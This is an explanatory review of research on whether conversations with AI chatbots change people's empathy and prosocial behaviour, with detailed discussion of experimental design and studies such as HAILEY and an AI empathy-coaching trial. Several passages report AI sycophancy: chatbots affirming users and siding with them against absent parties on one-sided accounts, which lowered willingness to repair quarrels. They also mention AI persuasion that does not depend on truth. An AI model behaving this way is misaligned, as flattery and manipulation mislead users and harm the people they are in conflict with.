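# Do conversations with AI change human empathy and prosocial behaviour? The evidence

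## What it means for an AI conversation to change how people treat each other

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary written or spoken language. Most current systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text. People use them for work and for company, but also in their dealings with one another, for example to word a condolence, prepare for an awkward talk or complain about a sister. Psychologists and computer scientists have recently begun running experiments on whether such conversations change how people feel about others and treat them.

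People commonly ask AI what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found such requests in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations. Of these guidance conversations, 12% were about relationships.

Researchers have studied several different effects of AI conversations, often under the same two words, "empathy" and "prosocial", and evidence of one effect doesn't establish the others. Suppose Ruth organised a weekend away without inviting her friend Dana, who learned of it from photographs and sent an angry message. Before replying, Ruth spends twenty minutes talking to a chatbot about whether she did anything wrong. Afterwards she may feel more or less sorry for Dana. She may understand better why the photographs hurt. Her reply may be warmer or colder than it would have been. She may intend to apologise, whether or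 not she then does. Over the following months she may see more of Dana, or less, perhaps because she now takes her troubles to the chatbot.

### The kinds of outcome

Felt empathy is what a person reports feeling or understanding of another's state. Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, divide it into emotion sharing (feeling what the other feels), perspective taking (seeing things from the other's point of view) and compassion (warmth or concern for the other). They treat personal distress separately, because a distressed person is attending to their own discomfort. Ruth, rereading Dana's message, might get a knot in her stomach and want the problem to go away, which could as easily lead her to mute Dana as to ring her. Felt empathy also changes from hour to hour. When Depow and Inzlicht prompted 246 American adults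 seven times a day for a week, questionnaires about empathic disposition explained only 3% to 15% of the variation in what people reported at a given moment.

Perspective-taking needs separate treatment because it is an act of imagination and can go wrong. *What is Sympathy?* distinguishes imagining what another person is going through from imagining what one would go through in their place. Ruth, who dislikes group holidays, might put herself in Dana's position and conclude that Dana is making a fuss about nothing. *Empathy is not so perfect!* points out that perspective-taking improves understanding only if the imagined picture is accurate. A chatbot that has only Ruth's account may help her form a false picture of Dana. *Descriptive Psychology and the Person Concept* reserves "felt empathy" for immersion in how the other feels "from within" and treats perspective-taking separately. The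 broader sense of felt empathy used above also includes a person's report of having understood the other.

Expressed empathy is the empathy a person shows in what they say or write, as judged by other people or a scoring model. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, scored messages higher for inviting the other person to say more, affirming their feelings and showing understanding. They scored messages lower for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and brushing feelings aside. These scores had almost no relation to how much the writers said they had empathised. For example, Ruth may feel dreadful but write, "Honestly, you'd have hated it, and there's always next year." Or she may still think Dana a nuisance but paste in a graceful paragraph from the chatbot, and Dana would have only the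 message to judge by.

Prosocial intention is a stated willingness to help, apologise to, cooperate with or repair things with another person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in experiments about quarrels. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about their own behaviour. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it. Participants could choose the highest rating without doing any of the things they were asked about. Prosocial behaviour is an observed act that benefits another person, usually with some effort or sacrifice by the person who acts. By that definition, Ruth has not acted prosocially until she has apologised to Dana.

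Some measures fall between ratings and observed behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, which take more effort than a rating but are not delivered apologies. *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), found that most people who discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o later reported following its advice. That is closer to behaviour, but it is still self-reported.

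Psychologists disagree about what makes an act prosocial and often do not define the term. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found a definition in only 70 of 273 relevant articles from four prominent journals. Some of these definitions depend on what the actor intends, others on what the act brings about or what a society values. If Ruth sends Dana an apology that explains why nobody wanted her along, and Dana ends up more hurt than before, the apology is prosocial under a definition based on intention but not under one based on consequences. Pfattheicher and colleagues also warn against assuming that findings about one kind of helping hold for another, so an experiment that ends with a donation to charity is weak evidence about apologies between friends. Findings about kindness towards the chatbot itself, the subject of *Exploring the Effects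 of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), are even weaker evidence about such apologies.

Any of these outcomes can change without the others. Ruth may come to see where Dana is vulnerable and use that to win the argument, in which case only her perspective-taking has improved. She may resolve to apologise and never do it. Or she may feel no sympathy but apologise anyway, because they are both going to the same wedding in June.

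To study attitudes toward a whole group, such as supporters of a rival political party, researchers usually measure outgroup warmth. This is how warmly a person rates a group they do not belong to, commonly on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Much of this work grew out of intergroup contact theory, the idea that meeting members of a group can reduce prejudice against it.

### Six roles for the AI

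The experiments also differ in what the AI is there to do, and for whom.

| Role | What the AI does | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Drafts or rewords a message that the user sends | The user and the person who reads the message |
| Coach | Gives the user practice or feedback in talking to others | The user and the people the user talks to later |
| Mediator | Works between people who disagree | Everyone in the disagreement |
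| Debater | Argues against a belief or attitude of the user's | The user and anyone the belief harms |
| Adviser | Discusses the user's own problem and what to do about it | The user, and indirectly the other person in the story |
| Companion | Offers friendship, romance or emotional support | The user |

Communication researchers already draw a similar line between editor and adviser. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, distinguish AI-mediated communication, in which the AI changes or produces the words, from AI-guided communication, in which the user asks how to handle a situation, such as whether to apologise after an argument, and then writes the words without the AI's help. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another taxonomy, by Tseng and Liang, that covers only relationship advice. In ordinary use the roles overlap. Ruth's chatbot starts as an adviser and becomes an editor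 when she asks it for a draft.

Researchers need to hear from whoever is supposed to benefit. When an AI edits Ruth's message to Dana, a researcher can ask Dana what she made of it. When the AI is an adviser or companion, Dana is absent, and researchers usually hear only from Ruth. The AI also has only Ruth's side, and Anthropic found that one common form of sycophancy in relationship conversations was agreeing, on the user's account alone, that the other party was in the wrong. In the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, an LLM played the person in trouble, so any benefit to a human being would have come in later conversations, which the researchers did not observe.

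The debater differs from the other cases because the user may not have asked for help changing their mind. The UK AI Security Institute has investigated what makes conversational AI persuasive, including model size, personalisation, further training and rhetorical strategy. None of these factors requires the AI's position to be true or good for the listener, and the benefit may go entirely to whoever chose the position.

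### Does it last, does it carry over, does it displace?

Researchers often measure outcomes within minutes of the conversation, but how much a change matters depends partly on how long it lasts. A later follow-up lets them calculate the share retained, which is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect measured straight after the conversation. If talking to a chatbot raises willingness to apologise by 0.4 points on the day and the difference a month later is 0.1 points, the share retained is 25%. An immediate benefit can also occur without a lasting one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users lifted their mood at the time but did not improve their psychosocial health over a month.

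Carry-over is a change in how a person treats other people that results from talking with an AI. Being patient with a simulated sufferer does not count as carry-over, and neither does rating a chatbot highly for understanding. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI may relieve social anxiety and bridge gaps in social skills, but warns that plentiful affirmation, without the disagreement and compromise that human relationships involve, may leave users with less practice at both. The 26 people Wan and Hwang interviewed reported that AI guidance had improved their empathy and communication. They may be right, but they were assessing themselves, and there was no evidence from their friends or partners.

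Displacement means that AI use replaces contact with people, a worry that earlier media also prompted. The same use of AI can displace human contact for one person but not for another. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees turned to AI only when she had no other option, so it is hard to identify anyone the chatbot replaced. Another found asking people for help embarrassing, "like I owe them a favor", so AI may well have replaced a conversation with a friend. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and links companionship use to less human interaction. But people choose how much they use such a service, and whatever drives that choice may also affect how much they see of others.

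### Randomised experiments, preregistration and effect size

Researchers cannot answer these questions from chat logs, however many a company holds. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. If Ruth apologises the next morning, she might have done so anyway after a night's sleep. Comparing chatbot users with non-users does not help much, because the two groups probably differ in age, temperament and the number of friends they could have rung.

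A randomised experiment uses chance to decide who has the conversation being tested. Researchers might recruit 800 people who have had a quarrel. A computer then assigns each person, with equal probability, to that conversation or to a comparison condition, which might be a different chatbot, a leaflet or nothing at all. Because the assignment is unrelated to anyone's temper or to how bad the quarrel was, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they end up further apart than chance would readily explain, the difference in treatment is the cause.

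An experiment establishes only a difference between its conditions. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that treated the user's conduct as justified with one that treated it as unjustified. They had no neutral condition, so they could not tell how far either AI moved people from where they would have been without AI. Kumar and colleagues used four conditions: no feedback, two videos totalling about a minute and a half, an AI coach, and the coach and videos combined. This let them separate the value of AI feedback from the value of instruction in general.

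Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis, with a date, before they see the data. By the usual standard, a measure on which the conversation has no effect will still show a "significant" difference one time in twenty. A researcher who tries twenty independent measures of this kind therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), and could publish that one and leave out the rest. A filed plan lets readers notice the omission. It also lets them distinguish planned analyses from exploratory ones within a paper. Cheng and colleagues preregistered their analysis of the rating of willingness to repair, but they describe their analysis of the letters, the measure nearest to behaviour, as exploratory.

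Effect size is the difference between conditions in standard deviations, where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The usual symbol is *d*:

*d* = (average in the tested condition − average in the comparison condition) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people who talked to the chatbot average 5.0 on a seven-point scale of willingness to apologise, the comparison group averages 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.6. The standardised difference, *d*, is then 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who talked to the chatbot will be more willing to apologise than a random person from the comparison group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. Published studies often report effects of about this size. For example, *AI for Proactive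 Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app, reports *d* = 0.23 for positive mood after four weeks and 0.33 after six.

Many papers report a β instead, and its units vary. Kumar and colleagues report β in standard deviations, so it can be compared with a *d*. Cheng and colleagues report it in raw points on the seven-point scale, so their β of −0.49 for willingness to repair after a live chat means a difference of about half a point. Their confidence interval and 800 participants imply a standard deviation near 1.9, which gives a *d* of roughly −0.26, about half the size of the β.

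Researchers also need more participants to detect a smaller effect. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) planned the live-chat experiment to detect a *d* of 0.1 or more with 800 participants. That looks optimistic, because by the standard formula, 800 people split evenly between two conditions give an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. Detecting a *d* of 0.1 with the same chance would take more than 3,000 people.

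## How to test whether a conversation had such an effect

To test whether a chatbot makes people like Ruth more likely to repair a quarrel, researchers have to decide what to measure, what to compare the chatbot with, how many people to recruit and when to follow up with them.

### Choosing the outcome

Felt empathy has to be measured by self-report, since only Ruth knows whether she feels sorry for Dana. But self-report is a poor guide to how she comes across. In the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Strict scoring might explain the gap, but researchers can't correct the self-ratings by lowering them all, because they were almost unrelated to the model's scores.

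Scoring text measures expressed empathy directly. A language model can score all 16,975 messages in that experiment, which few human raters would agree to do. But neither a model nor a human rater can tell whether Ruth meant what she wrote or how Dana would take it.

A choice with real consequences is harder to fake. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had participants choose between a real three-minute conversation with a stranger who supported the rival party and an unpleasant exercise, and then do whichever they chose. Such a choice shows that an attitude is strong enough to act on, at least in a brief conversation.

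Logs of what people did don't depend on their memory or on what they would like to believe. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, these people reported using AI much less than the comparison group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), but their ChatGPT logs showed no significant difference. Only 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up shared their logs, and the estimates from the logs were imprecise, so the self-reports may still have been right. Logs also miss a good deal. Phone records, for example, might show that someone rang a friend but not whether they apologised.

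Dana could say whether an apology helped, but people in a bitter quarrel may refuse to pass on the other person's address, which would leave a sample of mild quarrels. Researchers also have to decide what to tell Dana about who wrote the message, because people feel less heard when they believe an AI wrote it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a compromise, in which participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then discussed the same topic with a confederate, someone working for the researchers whom they believed to be another participant. This lets researchers observe carry-over as it happens. But participants have no history with the confederate, whereas Ruth's apology is difficult mostly because of her history with Dana.

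### Choosing the comparison

In the earlier invented trial, people who talked to a chatbot averaged 5.0 on willingness to apologise (standard deviation 1.6). Here we also assume that the chatbot was designed to encourage reconciliation, and we change only the comparison condition from row to row.

| Comparison condition | Its average | *d* | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 4.6 | 0.25 | Whether the chatbot is better than nothing |
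| AI chat about an unrelated topic | 4.6 | 0.25 | Whether the subject of the conversation matters, beyond chatting with an AI |
| Ordinary AI, same quarrel | 4.8 | 0.13 | Whether the special design adds anything |
| Writing about the quarrel in a journal | 4.9 | 0.06 | Whether the AI adds anything to reflecting alone |
| Talking to a friend | 5.2 | −0.13 | Whether the AI is as good as a friend |

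One team could correctly report that the chatbot makes people more willing to apologise, another that it has almost no more effect than a diary, and a third that it is less effective than talking to a friend. All three findings can be true because each uses a different comparison, though a newspaper would probably describe them as disagreeing.

If people who talk to a chatbot decide differently from people who don't, the cause could be the AI or the extra minutes they spent thinking about the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that partly separates the two. Control participants went straight to their final decision, while the others first talked for two and a half to four minutes with either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so any difference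 between their effects must come from the prompt. But the baseline chatbot may already tend to side with the user, in which case comparing the two measures only the effect of additional sycophancy.

Lira Luttges and colleagues had one control group debate with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, and another play the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterwards the pet group and the game group gave the rival party almost the same warmth ratings, 17.0 and 17.1 out of 100, so chatting with an AI had no visible effect of its own. This comparison can't show that the political discussion needed to be a conversation, because a page of facts about the other party might have worked as well.

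When a study compares talking to an AI with talking to a human, the results depend heavily on who the human is. A friend who knows both Ruth and Dana can offer things that a paid stranger can't. For someone who would never have called a friend, it is more relevant to compare the AI conversation with having no conversation.

Researchers can study people who already use AI by taking it away, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their comparison group gave it up too, for one day. But the effect of stopping isn't simply the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years might ring their mother when they lose access, whereas a new user might keep ringing theirs for months after starting to use it. The results also apply only to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

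### How many people

With two equal groups, the number needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect *d* is about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The formula assumes the usual 5% significance threshold, counting differences in either direction. It is based on the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate differs from the true value by chance. For a difference between two groups of *n* people each, measured in standard deviations, the standard error is √(2/*n*). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For estimates to be significant 80% of the time, the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.80² ÷ *d*², or 15.7 ÷ *d*².

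A trial needs about 393 people per group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2, and about 1,570 to detect *d* = 0.1. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so demanding comparisons need large samples. In the invented trial, detecting the chatbot's advantage over a journal would take about 4,000 people per group.

Researchers need fewer participants if they also measure everyone beforehand, because they can then adjust for stable differences between people. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, from 393 per group to about 142. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3, expecting to lose a fifth of them. Repeated measurements helped them find a smaller but still significant effect of 0.10 on loneliness.

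Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and each group has 250 people, measured once. The standard error is about 0.09, so an estimate has to reach about 0.175 to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction will then be at least 75% too large.

### Measuring how long an effect lasts

Suppose the estimated effect is 0.40 straight after the conversation and 0.16 a month later, so 40% remains. With 200 people in each group, the standard error is 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from −0.04 to 0.36. That interval includes both zero and 90% of the original estimate, so it doesn't show that the effect has gone, though readers may conclude this if researchers report that it was no longer significant. Even if the true effect at one month were 0.16, a study of this size would find it significant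 only about 36% of the time. To conclude that an effect has gone, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

The follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the analysis. Their chatbot immediately raised warmth towards the rival party by *d* = 0.46. A week later, the planned analysis gave an effect of 0.05, about a tenth of the original, which was not significant. But many ratings had bunched at the bottom of the scale, which that analysis handles badly. In an analysis of people's rank order, about 21% of the effect remained, and when the researchers added the follow-up from another of their experiments, the combined effect was 0.12 and significant. The researchers chose these analyses after making their plan, so the results deserve less weight. Even so, they suggest that the effect mostly faded rather than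 disappeared completely.

The share retained can fall even if the chatbot group hasn't changed back, because the comparison group may catch up as tempers cool. If the chatbot group stays at 5.0 on willingness to apologise while the comparison group rises from 4.6 to 5.0, the share retained is zero, although the chatbot group's average hasn't fallen. The conversation made the change happen sooner, which might matter a great deal if the people involved have to see each other soon. Researchers should therefore report each group's average as well as the difference. They should also calculate the initial and later effects from the same people, since those who return a month later may have responded differently at the start from those who don't.

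### Participants who guess the aim

Participants who guess what a study is about may answer to help the researcher, or occasionally to frustrate them. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the clues that reveal a study's aim. Researchers can measure their influence by telling some participants the hypothesis and seeing whether their answers shift. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) used deliberate hints in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds on the influence that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

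Online studies have found less evidence of demand effects, in which participants change their answers to fit what they think the researchers expect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people, some of whom took part in an intervention on attitudes to a group. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to their answers. *Demand effects in survey experiments* reached a similar conclusion from five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

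Participants' wish to please researchers is unlikely to produce an effect of half a standard deviation, but it could produce one of 0.1 or 0.2 on a rating scale. The risk is greater when only one group can guess the study's purpose. For example, people who have just spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about Republicans will have some idea why the next question is about Republicans, unlike a control group that discussed cats. One warning sign is an effect that appears in ratings but disappears when the kind answer requires a sacrifice.

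### Participants who leave, and participants whom researchers remove

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but people can then drop out for reasons connected with the treatment. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found drop-out rates of 30% to 50% in online experiments. By ignoring drop-out, they produced the false result that imagining putting on eyeliner makes people lose weight, presumably because more men than women dropped out of the eyeliner group. In another of their experiments, explaining one's views on gun rights seemed to reduce support for those rights. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of those asked to explain their views quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody quit the comparison group. Similarly, if a chatbot tells people they were partly to blame for a quarrel,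 the angriest could easily quit, and the chatbot would then appear to have made people calmer.

*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) recommends plotting drop-out at every question, separately for each condition. Drop-out before the treatment begins mainly limits whom the results apply to, while drop-out afterwards can bias the comparison between conditions. Of 131 articles in a journal of political experiments, 60% did not mention drop-out.

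Researchers can also calculate how much dropout could have distorted the result. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot and 100 don't. In the chatbot group, 90 return and 54 of them have apologised (60%). In the comparison group, 80 return and 40 of them have apologised (50%). If none of the missing chatbot users apologised and all of the missing comparison participants did, the true rates are 54% and 60%, and the chatbot made people less likely to apologise. Under the opposite assumption, the rates are 64% and 40%. The apparent gain of 10 percentage points could therefore be anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 24.

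A less drastic remedy is to give extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. Zhao and colleagues did this because 85.9% of their two-week group finished, against 74.3% of their one-day group. The gap may reflect money, since the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. The weighted results were similar to the unweighted ones. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers measured, which may not include the reason people left.

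Researchers also exclude some participants, usually for inattention, and this can cause the same bias. Lira Luttges and colleagues excluded people who switched browser tabs more than twice during the conversation or game, a rule they had preregistered. Their three-condition experiment ended with 198 people in the political chat, 244 in the pet chat and 237 in the game. Their one-week study ended with 524 in the political chat and 580 in the pet chat. These imbalances could be due to chance, but more people may also switch tabs during a political chat, so readers need to know how many people were excluded from each condition.

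Screening rules also have to stay the same from the plan to the published result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that their article and their analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, as Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They then issued corrected data in September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The new files show how many people dropped out or failed screening at each stage, which makes such a mismatch much easier to spot.

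### A model that marks its own lessons

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o both to coach participants and to score them, with the same list of good and bad habits for both tasks. Coached participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations, but some of that gain may come from learning what GPT-4o scores highly.

The researchers checked the scores against human judgement. They showed people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone in trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by 10 points, people chose the higher-scored conversation 93% of the time, and at 5 points 73%. At 1 point their choices were no better than chance. The researchers equate the coach's average gain, 2.9 points, with an observer preferring the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. That looks too high, since their own statistical model implies about 58%. The raters also judged a sample from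 across the whole range of scores, which supports the scoring in general but does not directly test the coaching. A stronger test would have people compare coached and uncoached writers without knowing which was which. Ideally, the people who received the messages would make the comparison.

### Correlations inside an experiment

Even a randomised trial usually randomises only which system people get. How much they use it and how it responds to them depend partly on the people themselves. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives an example from a four-day trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. Participants who received more praise from the agent had more doubts about their careers, but this was because people who started with more doubts drew more praise. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for initial doubts.

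People whom the agent pressed more often to decide also ended with more doubt, even after the same adjustment for their initial doubt and how much they had used the agent. The pressure may well have caused the doubt. But the agent could also have pressed harder because someone began to waver on the second day, and a measure of doubt taken before the first day would not capture that. The same problem arises when studies find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. To find out whether the amount of use matters, researchers have to assign it at random.

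## Helping people put empathy into words

People who want to comfort someone often don't know what to write. Conversational AI can help by improving their message as they type it, or by coaching them to write better ones on their own later. Researchers have tested both, mostly by measuring how much empathy the messages express. They have also studied how people feel about a kind message they believe an AI helped write.

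### Rewriting a reply while someone types it

TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their mental health and volunteers called peer supporters, most of them untrained, reply. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a writing assistant called HAILEY for these volunteers, which they describe in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*.

Suppose someone posts, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day," and a supporter types, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter clicks a prompt for help above the text box, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either edit or both, reword them, ignore them or ask for different ones.

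The new opening acknowledges the poster's trouble, which the old one brushed aside. The new ending is less clearly an improvement, because it gives advice in the form of a question, and Kumar and colleagues would probably mark it down as unsolicited.

HAILEY's edits are meant to raise a reply's score on a scale with three parts. Emotional reactions express warmth or compassion. Interpretations show that the writer understands what the other person feels or has been through. Explorations are questions about feelings and experiences the person hasn't spelled out. A reply gets 0, 1 or 2 for each, so the total runs from 0 to 6. A language model assigns the scores with about 80% accuracy.

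The edits come from a model called PARTNER, which Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) had described in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. PARTNER takes in the post and two consecutive sentences of the reply. It then either stops or generates a new sentence, which it inserts before, between or after the two or uses to replace one of them.

To train PARTNER, the researchers needed pairs of replies, one cold and one warm. No large collection of such pairs existed, so they worked backwards. They took warm replies, deleted the most empathic sentences and trained the model to put them back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward for each attempt:

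reward = 1.0 × gain in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

The gain in empathy is the new reply's score on the 0-to-6 scale minus the old one's. Fluency is the average (geometric mean) probability that a general language model gives to each word. Its weight of 10 offsets its small raw values, about 0.14 for PARTNER's typical output. Coherence measures whether the new sentence fits with its neighbours. Specificity measures how well the post and the reply predict each other. Without it, the model could get a good reward by answering everyone with "I understand how you feel." Training makes an edit more likely if its reward is above the average of the last 100, and less likely if it is below.

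### The HAILEY trial

The HAILEY trial was published in its final form in 2023, but the researchers recruited its 300 TalkLife supporters between April and September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. PARTNER was built on GPT-2, a much weaker model than those people use now. After a short lesson in empathy, each supporter replied to ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site. The researchers randomly assigned 139 supporters to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it.

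Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on the scale, and replies written without it averaged 1.48. The difference is 19.6%, but that is only 0.29 points, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The replies that the same posts had originally received on TalkLife averaged 1.11, so even the supporters without HAILEY scored 0.37 points above the original replies. The lesson may have helped them, or the study may have attracted people who care more than most about giving support.

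The scoring model had also supplied the reward used to train PARTNER, so the higher automatic score partly reflects that training. The judgements of 50 other TalkLife users, who compared pairs of replies to the same post, are better evidence. These users found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic in 46.9% of pairs and the unaided reply more empathic in 37.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. If we count ties as half, HAILEY won about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.17.

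The best-known figure from the trial is a 38.9% gain among the 91 supporters who said they found it hard to write replies, against 11.9% among the others. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and they asked about difficulty only at the end, when HAILEY could have affected the answers. Someone who had struggled until HAILEY helped might well have reported no difficulty. The supporters who did report difficulty would then differ between the trial's two groups, despite random assignment. A similar result for beginners is more trustworthy because the researchers asked about experience at the start. The 95 supporters new to peer support gained 33.7%, and the experienced ones 12.5%.

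The researchers could classify how 116 of the 139 supporters with access to HAILEY used it. About 16% consulted it for every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. Most commonly, supporters clicked a button to put a suggestion straight into their reply (65%). Another 18% took the idea and phrased it themselves, and 17% used nothing. Those who consulted HAILEY more tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that more use would have helped everyone. People who had access but never consulted it averaged 1.13, well below the 1.48 of the group without access. HAILEY is unlikely to have lowered their scores, since they never opened it, so they were probably less skilled or less interested to begin with.

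Some supporters complained that the suggestions would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing." This is a serious fault in a mental health support tool, because a supporter who accepts one without thinking may claim an experience they never had. Participants flagged 2.9% of the suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe. Most of these were merely irrelevant, but one contained a term related to self-harm that the filter had missed.

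The trial left out two important tests. The people who had written the posts never rated the replies because, the researchers say, asking them carried ethical risks. Supporters also never wrote another set of replies with HAILEY switched off. About 70% of those who had used it said they felt more confident about giving support, but the trial can't show whether their own skills improved.

The trial also couldn't show whether such a tool makes people more willing to help, because everyone in it had agreed to write ten replies. On a real platform, many people read a post, want to help and say nothing. *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer assistant that either drafts a whole reply or revises one the supporter has written. The 15 people interviewed said it made replying less of a burden. Nobody has yet measured whether that leads more people to reply, which would be a gain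 in prosocial behaviour and possibly a more important one than warmer wording.

### Practising on a simulated sufferer

Kumar and colleagues tried to make people better at expressing empathy, rather than improve individual messages. In their Lend an Ear experiment, 968 American adults each had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble. The character had lost a job or a parent, missed a promotion, felt unappreciated at work, or learned that a parent had cancer. The first conversation served as a baseline. Between conversations, participants received nothing, two short videos, written feedback from an AI coach, or both the videos and the coaching, depending on their condition. The coach had access to the conversation and answered follow-up questions, but it gave no help while participants were writing to the character.

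One participant's transcripts show the kind of change the researchers wanted. In the first conversation, with someone whose mother had just been diagnosed with cancer, the participant brought up their own mother's cancer, recommended a leave of absence and described going home for a month. In the third, after two rounds of coaching, they asked someone whose father had died, "what did you want him to know the most?"

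GPT-4o scored every conversation on six behaviours. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, in each condition compared with people who got no feedback. For the last three behaviours, a negative number is an improvement.

| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting the person to say more | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Affirming their feelings | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Showing understanding | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
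| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Dismissing their feelings | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | not significant | −0.22 | not significant |
| All six combined | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.26 |

The videos reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did, so people apparently only need to be told to stop giving it. The coach was much better at getting people to do something new, such as asking a good question, where it probably helps to have someone point out when you could have asked one.

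The researchers also counted how many individuals had reliably improved. A person's score varies from one conversation to the next even if their ability stays the same. The researchers estimated this random variation from the group without feedback, and called an improvement reliable if it was at least 1.96 times the variation's typical size. Reliable improvements were made by 21.6% of the people with the AI coach, 26.3% with coach and videos, 9.0% with videos alone and 2.9% with no feedback. Chance alone would put about 2.5% of people over the line, so the 2.9% is about what we would expect if practice without feedback taught people nothing. Many of the other coached participants may have made real improvements that were too small to stand out from the random variation, because a four-minute conversation is a rough measure of ability.

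Coached participants mostly didn't recite the coach's phrases. They used a complete example sentence in only 1.3% of conversations, and in about a quarter they reused a run of three words from an example, such as "it sounds like." Their messages differed from one another about as much as those of people without coaching. Replies from language models playing the supporter were much more alike.

### Feeling it and showing it

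Before the conversations, participants filled in two questionnaires about how empathic they generally were. Their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in expressed empathy and predicted it no better than their ratings of their own performance did. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to show it.

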